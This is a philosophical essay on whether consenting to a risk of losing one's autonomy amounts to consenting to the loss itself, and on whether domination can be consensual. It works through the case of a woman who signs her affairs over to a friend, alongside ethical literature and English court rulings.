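# Consenting to a risk of losing one's autonomy, and whether domination can be consensual

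## What consent, autonomy and domination mean here

Consent lets other people do things to us that they would otherwise have no right to do. Usually we consent to something limited, such as an operation, a loan or a guest in the house. But sometimes a person agrees to an arrangement that could leave her unable to run her own life. Selling oneself into slavery and vowing lifelong obedience are old examples, and leaving one's decisions to an automated system may turn out to be a new one.

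Suppose Agnes, a retired surveyor of sixty-eight, signs over the management of her affairs to Colin, a friend who used to be her accountant. Colin will pay her bills, invest her savings, deal with her doctors and, if necessary, decide where she lives. Agnes is lucid, nobody has pressured her, and she has never liked paperwork. She signs knowing that she may later be unable to reverse the decision. Her memory could fail, the money and contacts she would need to manage on her own again could all have passed to Colin, and one clause makes the arrangement final after five years.

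Did she permit only Colin's management, or also the condition in which she may end up? Could she value that condition, or at most tolerate the chance of it? If Colin one day holds unchecked power over her life, does he dominate her even though she agreed? People who disagree about these questions often mean different things by "consent", "autonomy" and "domination", so this section defines them first.

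### Consent as permission

The bioethicists DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, treat consent as the waiving of a right. A surgeon who cuts open a competent patient without his permission assaults him, but the same cut isn't assault if the patient has validly consented, because he has waived his claim against it. The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes giving consent as exercising a normative power, a power to change what people may or must do. Consent in this sense is something a person does, so an unexpressed feeling of acquiescence doesn't count, though people sometimes call that consent too.

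According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to another's doing something to her under a certain description, and that description limits what she has permitted. DeGrazia and Millum give the case of a researcher who collects blood samples from diabetics with their consent to diabetes research. Ten years later, she wants to use the samples to look for genes linked to heart disease and mood disorders. If the form, read as the donors could be expected to read it, restricts her to diabetes research, they have not consented to the new study, and she should ask them if she can easily reach them. Agnes's document raises the same difficulty. "Managing my affairs" plainly covers paying the gas bill and may cover selling her house, but the signature alone doesn't settle how much further it goes.

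Valid consent is consent that succeeds in making permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. The usual conditions are competence, voluntariness and adequate information. (DeGrazia and Millum count five, because they separate disclosing information from understanding it and add the outward sign of agreement, which may be a signature, a nod, or silence when the chair of a meeting asks for objections.)

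Competence is the ability to deliberate about a choice in light of one's own values and decide accordingly. The choice need not be rational. On the view DeGrazia and Millum favour, competence varies with the decision. A person may be competent to choose her clothes but not to decide whether to join a clinical trial. The Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health tailors its assessments of volunteers to each study. Agnes is competent to sign at sixty-eight. At eighty she might still be competent to choose her lunch but unable to follow Colin's accounts.

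Voluntariness is freedom from another person's illegitimate control. A woman who agrees to a medical procedure because her husband wants it, and because she fears what he will do otherwise, has not validly consented. Milder pressure is harder to judge. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a cancer patient who refuses chemotherapy until his medical team sends in a young doctor he is fond of. She laughs at his jokes and scolds him a little, and he agrees. They hold that the team manipulated him but that his consent is still valid, because he had the facts and was free to refuse. They concede that how much control is too much is a matter of judgement.

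The information condition is the most disputed. DeGrazia and Millum ask much more of the person who seeks consent than of the person who gives it. The person giving consent only has to understand that she is consenting, how one signals consent, and what the other party will now be allowed to do. They argue for this with two cases. In the first, Diego lets a friend crack his stiff neck, and the friend, who knows no more about necks than Diego does, injures him. In the second, an osteopath does the same thing, but knows the danger and doesn't mention it. Diego understands equally little in both cases, yet only the osteopath's silence seems to invalidate his consent. DeGrazia and Millum conclude that what matters is that nobody uses an advantage in knowledge to control the decision.

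Many writers take a more demanding view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent cites research participants who hear a full explanation of a trial but still overrate its benefits and play down its risks. On the demanding view, they have not given truly informed consent. The lenient view requires only that Colin tell Agnes what he knows and that she understand what he may now do. The demanding view also requires her to understand the risk of ending up unable to undo it, and it is doubtful how far anyone can do that in advance.

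Consent can be valid even when giving it is a bad idea. People validly consent to lip piercings that they later regret, while a deceived patient's consent is invalid even if the treatment is the best one for him. Joel Feinberg, in a passage that DeGrazia and Millum quote, thought that self-rule must include a right "to decide foolishly, to take big risks". So even if Agnes is unwise to consent, Colin may still have her permission.

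### The senses of autonomy

Autonomy is governing one's own life by one's own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as a capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and not by the product of manipulation or distortion. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) lists four meanings of the word: the capacity for self-government, the actual condition of governing oneself, a personal ideal, and a right. The capacity, the condition and the right matter much more for Agnes than the ideal does, because a person can have one of them without another.

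An adult in a furious temper has the capacity for autonomy but may not be exercising it. A competent patient whose hospital treats him against his refusal keeps both the capacity and the right to autonomy, but the hospital has overridden the right. DeGrazia and Millum base the right on the capacity, holding that everyone above a certain threshold of ability has the right equally, although no human being is completely autonomous.

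When Agnes signs, she exercises both her capacity and her right to decide. Suppose she then goes sailing for two years and leaves all decisions about her money to Colin. She has stopped using her own judgement about money, but she could start again at any time, so it would be odd to call this delegation a loss of autonomy.

The later years are harder to describe, and they have caused problems for theories of autonomy. In the 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed, roughly, that a person acts autonomously when she endorses, on reflection, the desire that moves her. Critics replied that a hypnotist might have planted the endorsement. John Christman therefore added a history test, which asks how she came to have the desire. This handles the hypnotist case, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes that the test runs into difficulty over someone who freely gives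 up her autonomy. Nothing in her history is objectionable, yet she no longer governs herself. It is sensible, then, to judge autonomy at a particular time. Agnes can be fully autonomous when she signs and still not be living autonomously ten years later.

Enoch adds a distinction that cuts across these senses. He thinks people care about autonomy for two reasons. One is sovereignty, which is having the last say over what is one's own to decide. The other is non-alienation, which is living in accordance with one's deep commitments. The two usually go together, but a person can lose one without losing the other. In Enoch's example, his daughter is worried about his health and refuses to pass him the salt at dinner, even when he insists. She violates his sovereignty because the decision was his, but he is no more alienated than before because none of his deep commitments is at stake.

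An act can also serve a person's deepest commitments without respecting her sovereignty. For example, a composer might insist on keeping a passage in her score that everyone else thinks is a mistake. Correcting it might serve her deepest musical commitments, to which she is temporarily disloyal, but correcting it over her objection would not respect her sovereignty.

Suppose Agnes has lost all say over her life, and Colin, a conscientious man, runs it exactly as her deep commitments would have had it. Her money goes to the lifeboats and her cat stays. She has kept a good deal of what non-alienation protects but nothing of what sovereignty protects. Enoch draws a political parallel, arguing that a dictatorship that happens to govern in line with all its subjects' deep commitments is still a dictatorship. He also argues that hypothetical consent, meaning the agreement a person would have given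 if asked under suitable conditions, can sometimes answer a worry about alienation but not one about sovereignty, where only the person's actual decision counts.

Enoch leaves open whether one of the two values is more basic. The Stanford entry on consent also points out a gap in the idea of sovereignty. If autonomy just means having the final say within a certain domain, it cannot explain why some matters fall inside that domain and others outside. The distinction between the two values is still useful, but it does not settle which decisions were Agnes's to keep or to give away.

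### Three ways to lose it

"Loss of autonomy" can mean three different things. The most obvious is loss of capacity. DeGrazia and Millum describe a woman with moderate Alzheimer's disease who recognises her family and still expresses preferences, but cannot recall what her doctor told her thirty seconds ago. She can no longer make her own decisions about treatment, even if other people preserve her choices and rights.

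A person may instead keep her mind but lose the options and standing she needs to use it. In DeGrazia and Millum's example, a man with chronic kidney disease can no longer pay for dialysis. He reasons well, but he would borrow at any rate of interest, or join any study that subsidised his care, because the alternative is death. They do not count such an offer as coercion, provided that the lender or researcher had no duty to help him, and they think that accepting it probably leaves him better off. Yet if the lender or researcher can set any terms they like, he is subject to their will. A person can also lose standing without being poor. If the bank and the doctor's receptionist will speak only to Colin, Agnes's opinions may have no effect, even if they are as sound as ever.

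The remaining kind of loss is losing the right to decide. Suppose a court, acting on a mistaken report, appoints a guardian for a man who was managing well. His mind and his savings haven't changed, but his signature is no longer legally binding.

These losses call for different remedies. The court can restore the man's right in an afternoon, and money would restore the kidney patient's options, but neither will bring back the memory that the woman with Alzheimer's has lost. Agnes has exposed herself to all three kinds of loss, but the five-year clause, if it binds her at all, threatens only her right.

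### Domination

A slave with a kind master may be left to do much as he pleases, even though the law allows the master to whip him at any time, for any reason or none. If freedom is the absence of interference, this slave is fairly free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* draws out a further implication, that he becomes freer as he learns to read his master's moods and keep on his good side. Republicans, meaning philosophers who take freedom to be independence from a master, find that absurd, because the slave acts with his master's permission, which the master can withdraw. Philip Pettit, in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), holds that a person suffers domination in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, say), misrepresenting it, or credibly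 threatening to do one of these. The master need never use the power, and the person under it need not know that it exists. In this report, domination means being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices when nothing effectively checks that power, whether or not it is used. Some theorists reject parts of this account, above all the claim that unused power is enough.

On this account, a master's kindness is not an effective check on his power, because he may stop being kind. Control by the person subject to the power is an effective check. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however hard she pleads. Bob can keep her from drinking that night, but he does not dominate her, because he acts on her instructions and answers to her for it. Agnes is in much the same position as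 Andrea during her first years with Colin. Later she may be unable to hold him to account, and if no court or relative can do it for her, she depends on his good will as the slave depended on his master's.

The literature has no settled definition of "consensual domination". *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* notes that many treatments in international relations use "hegemony" for domination that works through both coercion and consent, so that consent is one of the dominant state's instruments. In BDSM, consent is the principle under which one partner submits to another. Here the phrase has a broader meaning and refers to a relation of domination that the dominated person agreed to enter or agrees to remain in.

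That meaning requires a definition of domination that does not include wrongness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), theorists tend to agree that domination is unjust. If injustice is part of the word's meaning and consent removes injustice, "consensual domination" is a contradiction by definition. Pettit avoids this by using "arbitrary" power to mean unchecked power, which is a matter of fact. This usage leaves open whether Agnes's agreement excuses anything. It also matters which half of the definition applies to her. She agreed to enter the arrangement at sixty-eight. If at eighty she hates it and cannot leave, only her entry into it was consensual.

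## Consenting to a risk and accepting the outcome

When Agnes signed, she knew that she might one day be unable to get her affairs back from Colin. If we say that she therefore agreed to that outcome, we could mean several things. She may have been willing to run the risk. She may have permitted the act that created it, Colin's takeover of her money and correspondence. She may have given up any complaint she would have if the outcome occurred. Or she may have endorsed the outcome, thinking it good, or at least no worse than the life she had.

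A person can easily have one of these attitudes without the others. A cyclist in heavy traffic willingly risks a collision, but she doesn't permit any driver to hit her and would sue one who did. People also permit things they don't want. Bolinger's *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* gives the example of a man who lets someone he dislikes come to his party. A lender who forgives a friend's missed payments gives up a complaint about something he never permitted. And a householder may be glad that burglars took an ugly clock he inherited, although he didn't permit them to take it and is entitled to have it back.

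Consent to a risk here means permission for the act that creates the risk. It usually goes with willingness to run the risk. Giving up one's complaint about the harm and endorsing the harm are further steps, and anyone who wants to hold Agnes to either must show that she took it.

### When a bad risk is worth running

A little arithmetic shows why someone can sensibly run a risk of something she would never choose. Suppose Agnes puts three conditions on a single scale of value. S is the status quo, in which she does her own paperwork. G is the good result, in which Colin manages everything well and she can take over again whenever she likes. L is the bad result, in which she is stuck. Let p be the probability of L. If she goes by expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, she signs when

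(1 − p)G + pL > S.

The left side equals G − p(G − L), so the condition becomes p(G − L) < G − S. Since G is better than L, she can divide by the difference between them:

p < (G − S)/(G − L).

The top of the fraction is what she stands to gain over her present life, and the bottom is the distance between the best and worst results. With S = 50, G = 60 and L = 0, the threshold is 10/60, so she accepts any risk below one in six. At a risk of one in ten, for instance, the arrangement has an expected value of 54, which beats 50. Yet L is fifty points below her present life, five times as far below it as G is above. (The zero doesn't mean that L is worthless. Adding a hundred to all three numbers leaves the threshold where it was.)

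If p is 1, the good result can't happen and the left side is just L. Agnes should then sign only if L is better than S. It isn't, so she should refuse, however attractive G is. Her willingness to sign when the risk is one in ten is therefore no evidence that she would accept the loss itself, since she can sign while thinking the loss dreadful throughout.

Some people will object that nothing can compensate for losing autonomy, so no number for L is low enough. Lowering L shrinks the threshold, to one in thirty at L = −240 and one in a hundred at L = −940. As L falls without limit, the threshold approaches zero, and in the limit no finite benefit could justify any chance of loss.

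Treating L as infinitely bad doesn't work, though it may seem the proper way to take autonomy seriously, because Agnes could also lose her autonomy without signing, for example by having a stroke. If q is the probability of L when she doesn't sign, she has to compare (1 − p)G + pL with (1 − q)S + qL. When L is infinitely bad and both probabilities are above zero, both options are infinitely bad, and the comparison gives no answer even if one risk is a million times the other. Finite values avoid this problem. If q is one in twenty and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold for signing rises from one in six to just over one in five, because her present life is less secure than she had assumed.

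She could avoid infinities by first minimising the chance of losing her autonomy and considering everything else only to break ties. This rule gives answers, but under it she would have to live with a painful hip for the rest of her life if the anaesthetic for an operation to fix it added the slightest risk of brain damage. Hardly anyone lives like this, even among people who say that autonomy is priceless.

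Expected value isn't the only defensible way to choose. A cautious person might give extra weight to the worst case, and her threshold would then be lower than one in six. It would normally still be above zero, which is all the argument needs. (Small risks also add up if she runs them again and again, so a threshold for a single choice is not a threshold for a habit.)

### Foreseeing a harm and permitting it

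Agnes can use the formula to decide whether to sign, but it has no bearing on what Colin may do afterwards. The philosopher Jeff McMahan gives a similar case in *Killing in War* (2009). Someone who walks through a dangerous district late at night accepts a risk of being mugged, and he may be right to accept it if the detour is long and the risk is small. But he hasn't waived his right against being mugged, so the mugger can't justify the attack by pointing out that his victim knew the risk.

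Some people compare war to a boxing match, as Kenyon explains in *Neither Present, Nor Enough*. They argue that a soldier gives up his right not to be attacked when he joins an army, much as a boxer gives up his right not to be hit when he steps into the ring. McMahan answers that a soldier who defends his country against an unjust invasion accepts the risk of attack without permitting it. In *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a 2006 lecture, he calls it absurd to imagine that people forced to fight by an invasion consent to being killed by the invaders.

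The boxing-match view still has supporters. In *Power to Undertake the Duty of Obedience*, Benbaji argues that soldiers are morally equal because the rules of war rest on mutual consent. He cites Thomas Hurka, who gives weight to the fact that soldiers enlist voluntarily. McMahan considers a version of this argument in which soldiers would agree in advance to rules allowing both sides to fight, since none of them knows which side will be in the right. He replies that they would do better to agree to fight only when they could reasonably believe their cause was just, because fewer of them would then die in unjust wars.

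Whichever side is right about soldiers, the dispute suggests that taking a risk amounts to permission only when a commonly known rule makes it so. Everyone knows that stepping into a boxing ring means letting your opponent hit you, but no such rule makes walking down a dark street permission to be attacked. To count as permission, enlisting would have to be more like entering the ring, and that is hard to believe of a man who takes up a rifle because foreign troops have reached his village.

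Suppose Agnes can choose between two arrangements, each with a one in six chance that she will lose control of her affairs for good. In the first, the danger is that the stress of the handover will bring on an illness that destroys her memory. In the second, the danger is that Colin will decide to keep control when she asks for it back. If the possible results are as good and as bad in one arrangement as in the other, the formula treats the two alike. But if the bad result comes about in the second case, Colin wrongs her unless she gave him permission to keep control, while in the first case he may have done nothing wrong. The probability of the bad result can be the same whether or not she gave that permission.

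The claim that foreseeing a result amounts to consenting to it has been discussed most fully in the debate about abortion. Tuerkheimer (2025), in *Unwanted Pregnancy*, traces abortion bans that make an exception only for rape to this claim. On this reasoning, a woman who was not raped consented to sex and therefore to the pregnancy. Van der Breggen (2022), a critic of abortion, defends the general principle. He finds it odd to say that someone could consent to lighting a match in a room full of petrol but not to the fire, or to smoking but not to cancer. He also argues that a gambler is responsible for his losses because he knew he might lose.

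David Boonin replied to arguments of this kind in *A Defense of Abortion* (2003) with a story about two men in a restaurant. One finishes his meal and leaves some money on the table when he goes, which by convention gives it to the waiter. The other puts a wad of notes on the table while he eats because it is uncomfortable to sit on. His friend warns him that he may forget it, and he does. He put the money there voluntarily and foresaw that he might leave it behind, but he hasn't given it to the waiter.

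Van der Breggen's examples don't meet this reply, because in none of them does a person foresee that someone else may take what he has not agreed to hand over. The smoker can't grant or refuse permission to a fire or a cancer. The gambler's case does involve another party, but he agreed that the casino could keep his stake if he lost. (Someone who stakes her own liberty on a bet has tried to make the same sort of agreement, which raises problems of its own.) As an article published by FindLaw puts it, the equation of the risk with consent is not self-evident.

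Van der Breggen ends up with a more plausible claim, that people accept responsibility for the consequences they risk. Responsibility doesn't require consent. The *Handout on the Responsibility Objection* (2020), a teaching document on Boonin, states two such principles. Under the first, if your voluntary act foreseeably leaves someone needing your help to survive, and he would otherwise have been fine, he has a right to that help. Under the second, he has the same right even if he would never have existed without your act. Boonin's defence of abortion depends on rejecting the second. Both principles concern what a risk-taker owes to a person in need, so neither can show that a victim gave a thief or a usurper permission. If Agnes's folly leaves her niece to sort out the mess Colin made, Agnes may owe her niece something, but it doesn't follow that Colin was allowed to make it.

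### Surgery and the second decision

Surgery seems to be a counterexample. A patient who consents to an operation with a known risk of nerve damage normally can't claim that the surgeon wronged him merely because the damage occurred. Why does his consent cover the harm when the walker's willingness does not?

Bolinger's account of consent suggests an answer. She imagines a world in which operating on someone is permissible only if he really wants it. Arnold asks Beth to perform an operation that would probably improve his life. Beth has reason to refuse, since people are often wrong about what they want, and if Arnold is wrong, she will have violated his rights and may owe him compensation. In the actual world, Arnold can solve this problem by consenting, which allows him to "own" the risks, as Bolinger puts it. If he consents, Beth does not wrong him by operating, even if he deceived himself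 about his desires.

In surgery, the patient permits the act that may injure him. If the surgeon cuts as agreed and something goes wrong, nobody has made a further decision to harm him. In the dangerous district, the harm comes from the mugger's decision, which the walker never permitted. A single operation can include both kinds of risk. The patient's consent covers nerve damage caused by a careful surgeon, but it doesn't cover her removing a healthy kidney to sell, even if he had read about such thefts and thought the hospital a likely place for one.

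Consent can cover a second decision. Boxers, for example, permit punches that their opponents freely decide to throw, and Agnes could in principle write, "After five years, keep control if you think it best." But the second decision requires a further permission, which we can't infer just from her having foreseen that decision.

Someone who has been given permission to act may still be unable to rely on it. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, adapts a case from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon in which officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian is injured taking a short cut across the site. Whether he has a complaint against the officials depends on whether they had a good reason to dig, took reasonable care and publicised the danger, as well as on what was in his mind. Dougherty draws from this the principle that if you have a duty to help someone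 make a decision, and your failure in that duty explains why he decided as he did, you can't appeal to his decision to justify interfering with him. A doctor who doesn't mention that removing a man's prostate will make him sterile can't rely on the man's signature if he was unwilling to become sterile. If the missing information would have made no difference to his decision, he may still complain of negligence, but he can't use the principle to complain that the doctor's silence produced his consent.

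A complaint is therefore always against somebody and about something. The walker has a complaint against the mugger, but he may have none against the friend who urged him to take a taxi, and perhaps none against a council that lit the streets and put up warnings. Agnes might likewise release Colin from blame for honest mistakes in her investments but keep every complaint about dishonesty.

A loss of autonomy can follow either pattern. If Agnes forgets how to manage money because Colin is doing exactly what she asked, the loss results from the act she permitted, as nerve damage can result from surgery. If she loses her capacity through illness, there may be no one for her to permit or blame. But if the loss depends on someone choosing to take control, or to keep it when she wants it back, her case resembles the walker's, and her willingness to run the risk doesn't excuse that person.

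Holding on is the awkward case because Colin may just carry on paying the bills. But each payment uses her money, so each needs her permission. If her consent is revocable and she withdraws it, any further payment is a new interference, even if it is the same payment he made before. The five-year clause is an attempt to stop her from withdrawing consent. Whether such a clause can bind her is a separate question from whether she knew that Colin might rely on it.

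### Where courts draw the line

Judges have had to settle this for people who knew of a danger and were then hurt. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), the plaintiff drilled holes in rock for a firm of railway contractors while a nearby crane sometimes swung stones over his head without warning. He knew it was dangerous and kept working, until a stone fell and injured him. His employers relied on the maxim *volenti non fit injuria* (a willing person suffers no wrong). A majority of the House of Lords held that the maxim did not apply merely because he knew about the danger and stayed in the job. Lord Halsbury thought it applied only if the worker had consented to the particular thing that created the risk and had agreed to take the risk on himself.

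Lord Bramwell dissented. He saw a bargain in which the worker had judged the pay worth the danger and had not asked for compensation on top. His argument has some force, since a worker may have sold his right to complain if his employer openly paid him extra to give up his claims. But a worker can judge that a job is worth its dangers, as in the threshold formula, and still fully expect to sue if his employer's negligence injures him. Bramwell needed evidence that the worker had also agreed to give up his claims, and the wage alone was not enough.

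The Court of Appeal in England considered the risk of infection in *R v Dica* (2004). Dica knew that he had HIV and had unprotected sex with two women, who became infected. At his trial for recklessly inflicting grievous bodily harm, the judge ruled that he would have no defence even if the women had consented to the risk of infection. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a person could legally consent to the risk of catching a serious disease, but not to being deliberately infected with one. The judges thought that the criminal law should not interfere when a couple refuse contraception on religious grounds despite knowing that one of them has HIV, or when a couple try for a child although pregnancy could kill the wife. They also held that agreeing to sex did not in itself mean agreeing to the risk of infection. They quashed the convictions and ordered a retrial so that a jury could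 consider what the women had known and accepted.

A year later, in *R v Konzani* (2005), the same court considered the argument that anyone who agrees to unprotected sex agrees to all its risks. Konzani had concealed his HIV infection from three women and infected them. The court upheld his convictions because the women's acceptance of the general risks of unprotected sex did not amount to informed consent to the specific risk of HIV that he had hidden from them. The judges accepted that a woman could still give informed consent if she learned of her partner's condition in some other way, for example because she met him while he was being treated for it in hospital. The ruling fits Dougherty's principle well, since Konzani could not appeal to choices that his own concealment had shaped.

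*Dica* gives the clearest legal support for separating the risk from the outcome, because the court allowed consent to the risk of infection but not to deliberate infection. Moral rules don't follow directly from these judgments, though. Consent to deliberate infection fails in English law partly for reasons of public policy, and a philosopher who thinks that adults may consent to almost anything could reject those reasons and still keep the distinction.

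In American injury law, courts have often used the phrase "assumption of risk" for several different defences, which has caused confusion. The Supreme Court of New Jersey wrote in 1963 that the phrase was so apt to create mist that it was "better banished from the scene". *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (2002) lists the usual varieties (express, implied primary and implied secondary) and notes a proposal in the Restatement (Third), an influential summary of American law, to replace them with more precise ideas. A defendant might argue that the injured person signed a waiver, that he owed her no duty or did not breach one, or that her own carelessness contributed to the injury. Her carelessness may reduce what she can claim, but being careless is not the same as giving permission. Some legislatures have instead kept the language of acceptance. Under a Vermont statute, people who take part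 in a sport accept its obvious and necessary dangers as a matter of law, whatever they had in mind.

### When the harm is almost certain

Suppose muggers rob nineteen out of every twenty people who use the street at night. Pruss, a philosopher who discusses a similar case, thinks that even then the walker does not consent to being robbed, because consent seems to involve an intention, and expecting something falls short of intending it. He adds a case in which even intention may not be enough. A police officer carries a purse as bait. She intends a thief to take it, and she has made that as likely as she can. If she consented, the thief would not be stealing, but he plainly is, so she did not consent. If that is right, a harm that depends on someone else's wrongful choice could be completely certain without being permitted.

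Accepting a very high risk can still be evidence of what a person values. Suppose S = 50 and G = 60, as before, but Agnes signs despite a 90% chance of being stuck. This is worth doing only if L is above about 48.9, so she would have to regard being stuck as scarcely worse than her present life. Or perhaps she values the good result far more than we thought. If L is still 0, G would have to exceed 500. An onlooker can't tell from her choice alone which explanation is correct. And even if she does think being stuck is hardly a loss, that is a fact about her preferences, and Colin still needs permission.

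Certainty matters more when the harm is part of what the person permitted. A patient who agrees to have his leg amputated can't complain that he allowed the cutting but only risked the loss of the leg. The same would be true of Agnes if her document took away her right to decide on the day she signed it. She could not call that loss a mere risk of the arrangement, because the arrangement would consist in the loss. (Her consent might still be invalid for some other reason.)

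Some cases fall in between. A patient may agree to radiotherapy that almost always causes infertility, though he doesn't want to be infertile and infertility isn't the purpose of the treatment. If his doctor told him of this effect and he permitted the treatment under that description, he can't reasonably say that she wronged him by causing it, even though he never endorsed the harm. His consent extends to the outcome because of how the act was described and because no one later decided to harm him. The walker's case shows that a 95% probability of harm would not have been enough on its own.

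### Whether being put at risk is a wrong in itself

Imposing a risk on someone might require their consent even if the harm never happens. In *Smith v. Zwolinski Again*, a debate on the website Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Matt Zwolinski borrows an example in which someone puts one bullet in a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at your head and pulls the trigger. If the chamber is empty you are unhurt, but most people would say he still wronged you. But nearly everything we do imposes some risk on others. A motorist may have a heart attack at the wheel, yet nobody thinks she needs the consent of every pedestrian she passes.

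McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* also starts from the judgements that we may impose some risks on people only with their consent and others without it, and that in at least some cases we owe compensation if harm results. A theory of risk has to explain which risks require consent. The size of the risk can't be the whole explanation, since someone who fires a revolver with a million chambers at you for fun has less excuse than a motorist who exposes you to a greater danger on her way to work.

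In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek explains the wrong of imposing a risk as a loss of autonomy. Exposing a person to risk, he argues, is like setting a trap on a path that she might take. Even if she never steps in it, the path is no longer a safe option for her. Since autonomy requires a range of acceptable options, imposing the risk diminishes her autonomy whether or not she comes to harm. Oberdiek holds that people have a right against risks that cannot be justified to them, but he doesn't infer that all risks need consent. On his view, the ordinary dangers of traffic may well be justifiable.

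This account may have trouble with cases in which the harm could never have happened. If the cylinder had already stopped at an empty chamber, it isn't obvious what safe option the victim lost. Oberdiek can reply that risk depends on people's evidence, and that nobody had reason to think the chamber was empty. But then it is harder to see how a fact about evidence can close off an option the way a trap does. A rival explanation is that putting people at risk frustrates their desire not to be at risk. This covers the sleeping victim, but not someone who doesn't care about her own safety, and surely the gunman wrongs her too.

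If Oberdiek is even partly right, Colin needs Agnes's consent to expose her to the risk of being stuck, and he would have wronged her by doing so secretly even if all had gone well. But her consent to that risk doesn't permit him to deliberately make her stuck. Suppose a woman lets an archer shoot an apple off her head, accepting what she estimates is a one-in-fifty chance of being hit. If he aims carefully at the apple and a gust of wind carries the arrow into her, he has done only what she allowed. But her accepting that chance doesn't permit him to aim at her forehead.

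### Risks too high to permit

Medical research raises the question of whether there is a limit to the risk that competent adults may consent to. A study might enrol ten such adults, each with a 50% risk of dying, for a one in ten thousand chance of finding a slightly better treatment for a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefit could outweigh the deaths, and a strict utilitarian would have no objection in principle. Some libertarians would also allow the study, because the volunteers decide what to do with their own bodies. Most review committees would reject it, even though most regulations set no upper limit on risk for consenting adults.

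A common reason for refusing such a study is that it would damage public trust in research, but this makes the objection depend on publicity. If the researchers could keep the study secret, or if a war dominated the news, the same risk would become acceptable, which can't be right. Another approach compares research with other dangerous services to the public, such as firefighting or donating a kidney. This helps keep the rules consistent, but it doesn't explain why those risks are acceptable.

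Some research ethicists therefore look for the limit in consent. They start from the idea that we have the power to consent because having it is good for us. For example, it lets us invite visitors into our homes without letting everyone in. But people make mistakes, and a power to permit anything would expose them to disastrous ones. On this view, consent can't make an act permissible if people would be better off without the power to permit acts of that kind. A power to let others play Russian roulette with us would lead to many deaths and would rarely be worth having. The same is true of a power to let researchers impose a 50% risk of death on us for the benefit of strangers. So the volunteers' signatures in the imaginary study don't give the researchers permission.

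The research ethicists ask which general power of consent it would be best for ordinary, fallible people to have. They do not say that consent works only when the particular choice is good for the person who makes it. That stricter rule would abolish the freedom to decide foolishly that Feinberg defended, prevent people from making even small sacrifices for others, and give prudent people wider powers of consent than imprudent ones. Because the power the ethicists describe is general, a volunteer whose own values put her above the threshold in the formula may still be unable to permit the study.

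The argument's weak point is the phrase "acts of that kind". A mother might accept a 50% risk of death in an operation that was the only way to save her daughter, and many people would think her consent good. McMahan similarly holds that consent can help make killing someone permissible if the person has a good reason to die, such as giving his organs to save his child, but that killing a willing opponent in a duel is generally wrong. So the limit depends on what the risk is for as well as its size, and the answer changes with how broadly we describe the act. Defenders of the argument accept this, and add that we can't choose between a ceiling of one in 8,000 and one of one in 10,000 by theory alone.

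Others reject the premise that our power to consent rests on our interests. They think people have it simply because they are autonomous. On that view, people's frequent misuse of the power is a weaker reason to conclude that they lack it, and more argument is needed to justify a limit on how much risk they can consent to.

A risk to autonomy is also different from a risk of death, and the ceiling may differ too. Most people benefit a great deal from being able to appoint someone to manage their affairs, even though some managers turn out to be thieves. It is much less clear that people benefit from being able to hand over everything permanently. The interests argument would therefore probably allow Agnes's first five years with Colin, but anyone defending the final clause would have to say who is better off for being able to sign such a clause.

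## Whether consent to an irreversible loss can be informed and binding

Under the last clause of Agnes's document, she can't take back control of her affairs after five years. Suppose she asks for it back at seventy-four, while clear-headed, and Colin replies that she agreed in advance that he could refuse. Does her earlier agreement permit him to keep control?

An irreversible result isn't enough to make consent suspect. In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) imagines a woman who asks for a trendy tattoo that she will regret when fashions change. Giving it to her seems permissible if she will enjoy it for long enough. By the time she regrets it, the tattooist will have finished years ago, so she can't tell him to stop. Colin, however, would have to keep acting against Agnes's stated wishes with each payment. She has tried to give him irrevocable consent, meaning permission that continues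 even if she withdraws it. Her arrangement may also leave her unable to object, or with no wish to.

### The canyon swing

In 2013, a video of a couple on a canyon-swinging trip went viral. The woman, Jessica, stands at the edge of a cliff, about to drop a hundred metres on a rope, and can't bring herself to jump. Her boyfriend, Clayton, repeatedly counts down from five. She tells him she no longer wants to jump and doesn't want him to push her, and he assures her he won't. Then he pushes her and laughs as she swings into the canyon. One commenter called him a monster, but Jessica later told an interviewer that she had asked him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he had.

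Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, argues that Clayton still wronged Jessica. Sun's argument covers only high-stakes consent to what other people do to our bodies, where acting without permission would be a serious wrong. She holds that such consent is always revocable. On this view, Jessica's permission was valid until she withdrew it at the edge, and Clayton then pushed her without it.

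Clayton might defend himself by appealing to what Jessica said beforehand. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and most people think the crew were right to ignore him when he begged to be untied. His calm decision seems to represent him better than his frenzied one, and perhaps the same is true of Jessica. Sun replies with a case in which a woman agrees to have sex, knowing that she will be afraid, but is too frightened when the time comes and says no. If her partner goes ahead, he rapes her, and the more distraught she is, the worse his act seems. Fear is a legitimate reason to change one's mind, and people underestimate its strength when they are calm.

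Sun adds that we should set high standards for giving consent and low ones for withdrawing it, because the two possible mistakes are so unequal. Someone who acts on consent that no longer exists violates another person's body. Someone who holds back despite having permission usually does no wrong. (There are exceptions, as when a person has asked for help that she will badly need.)

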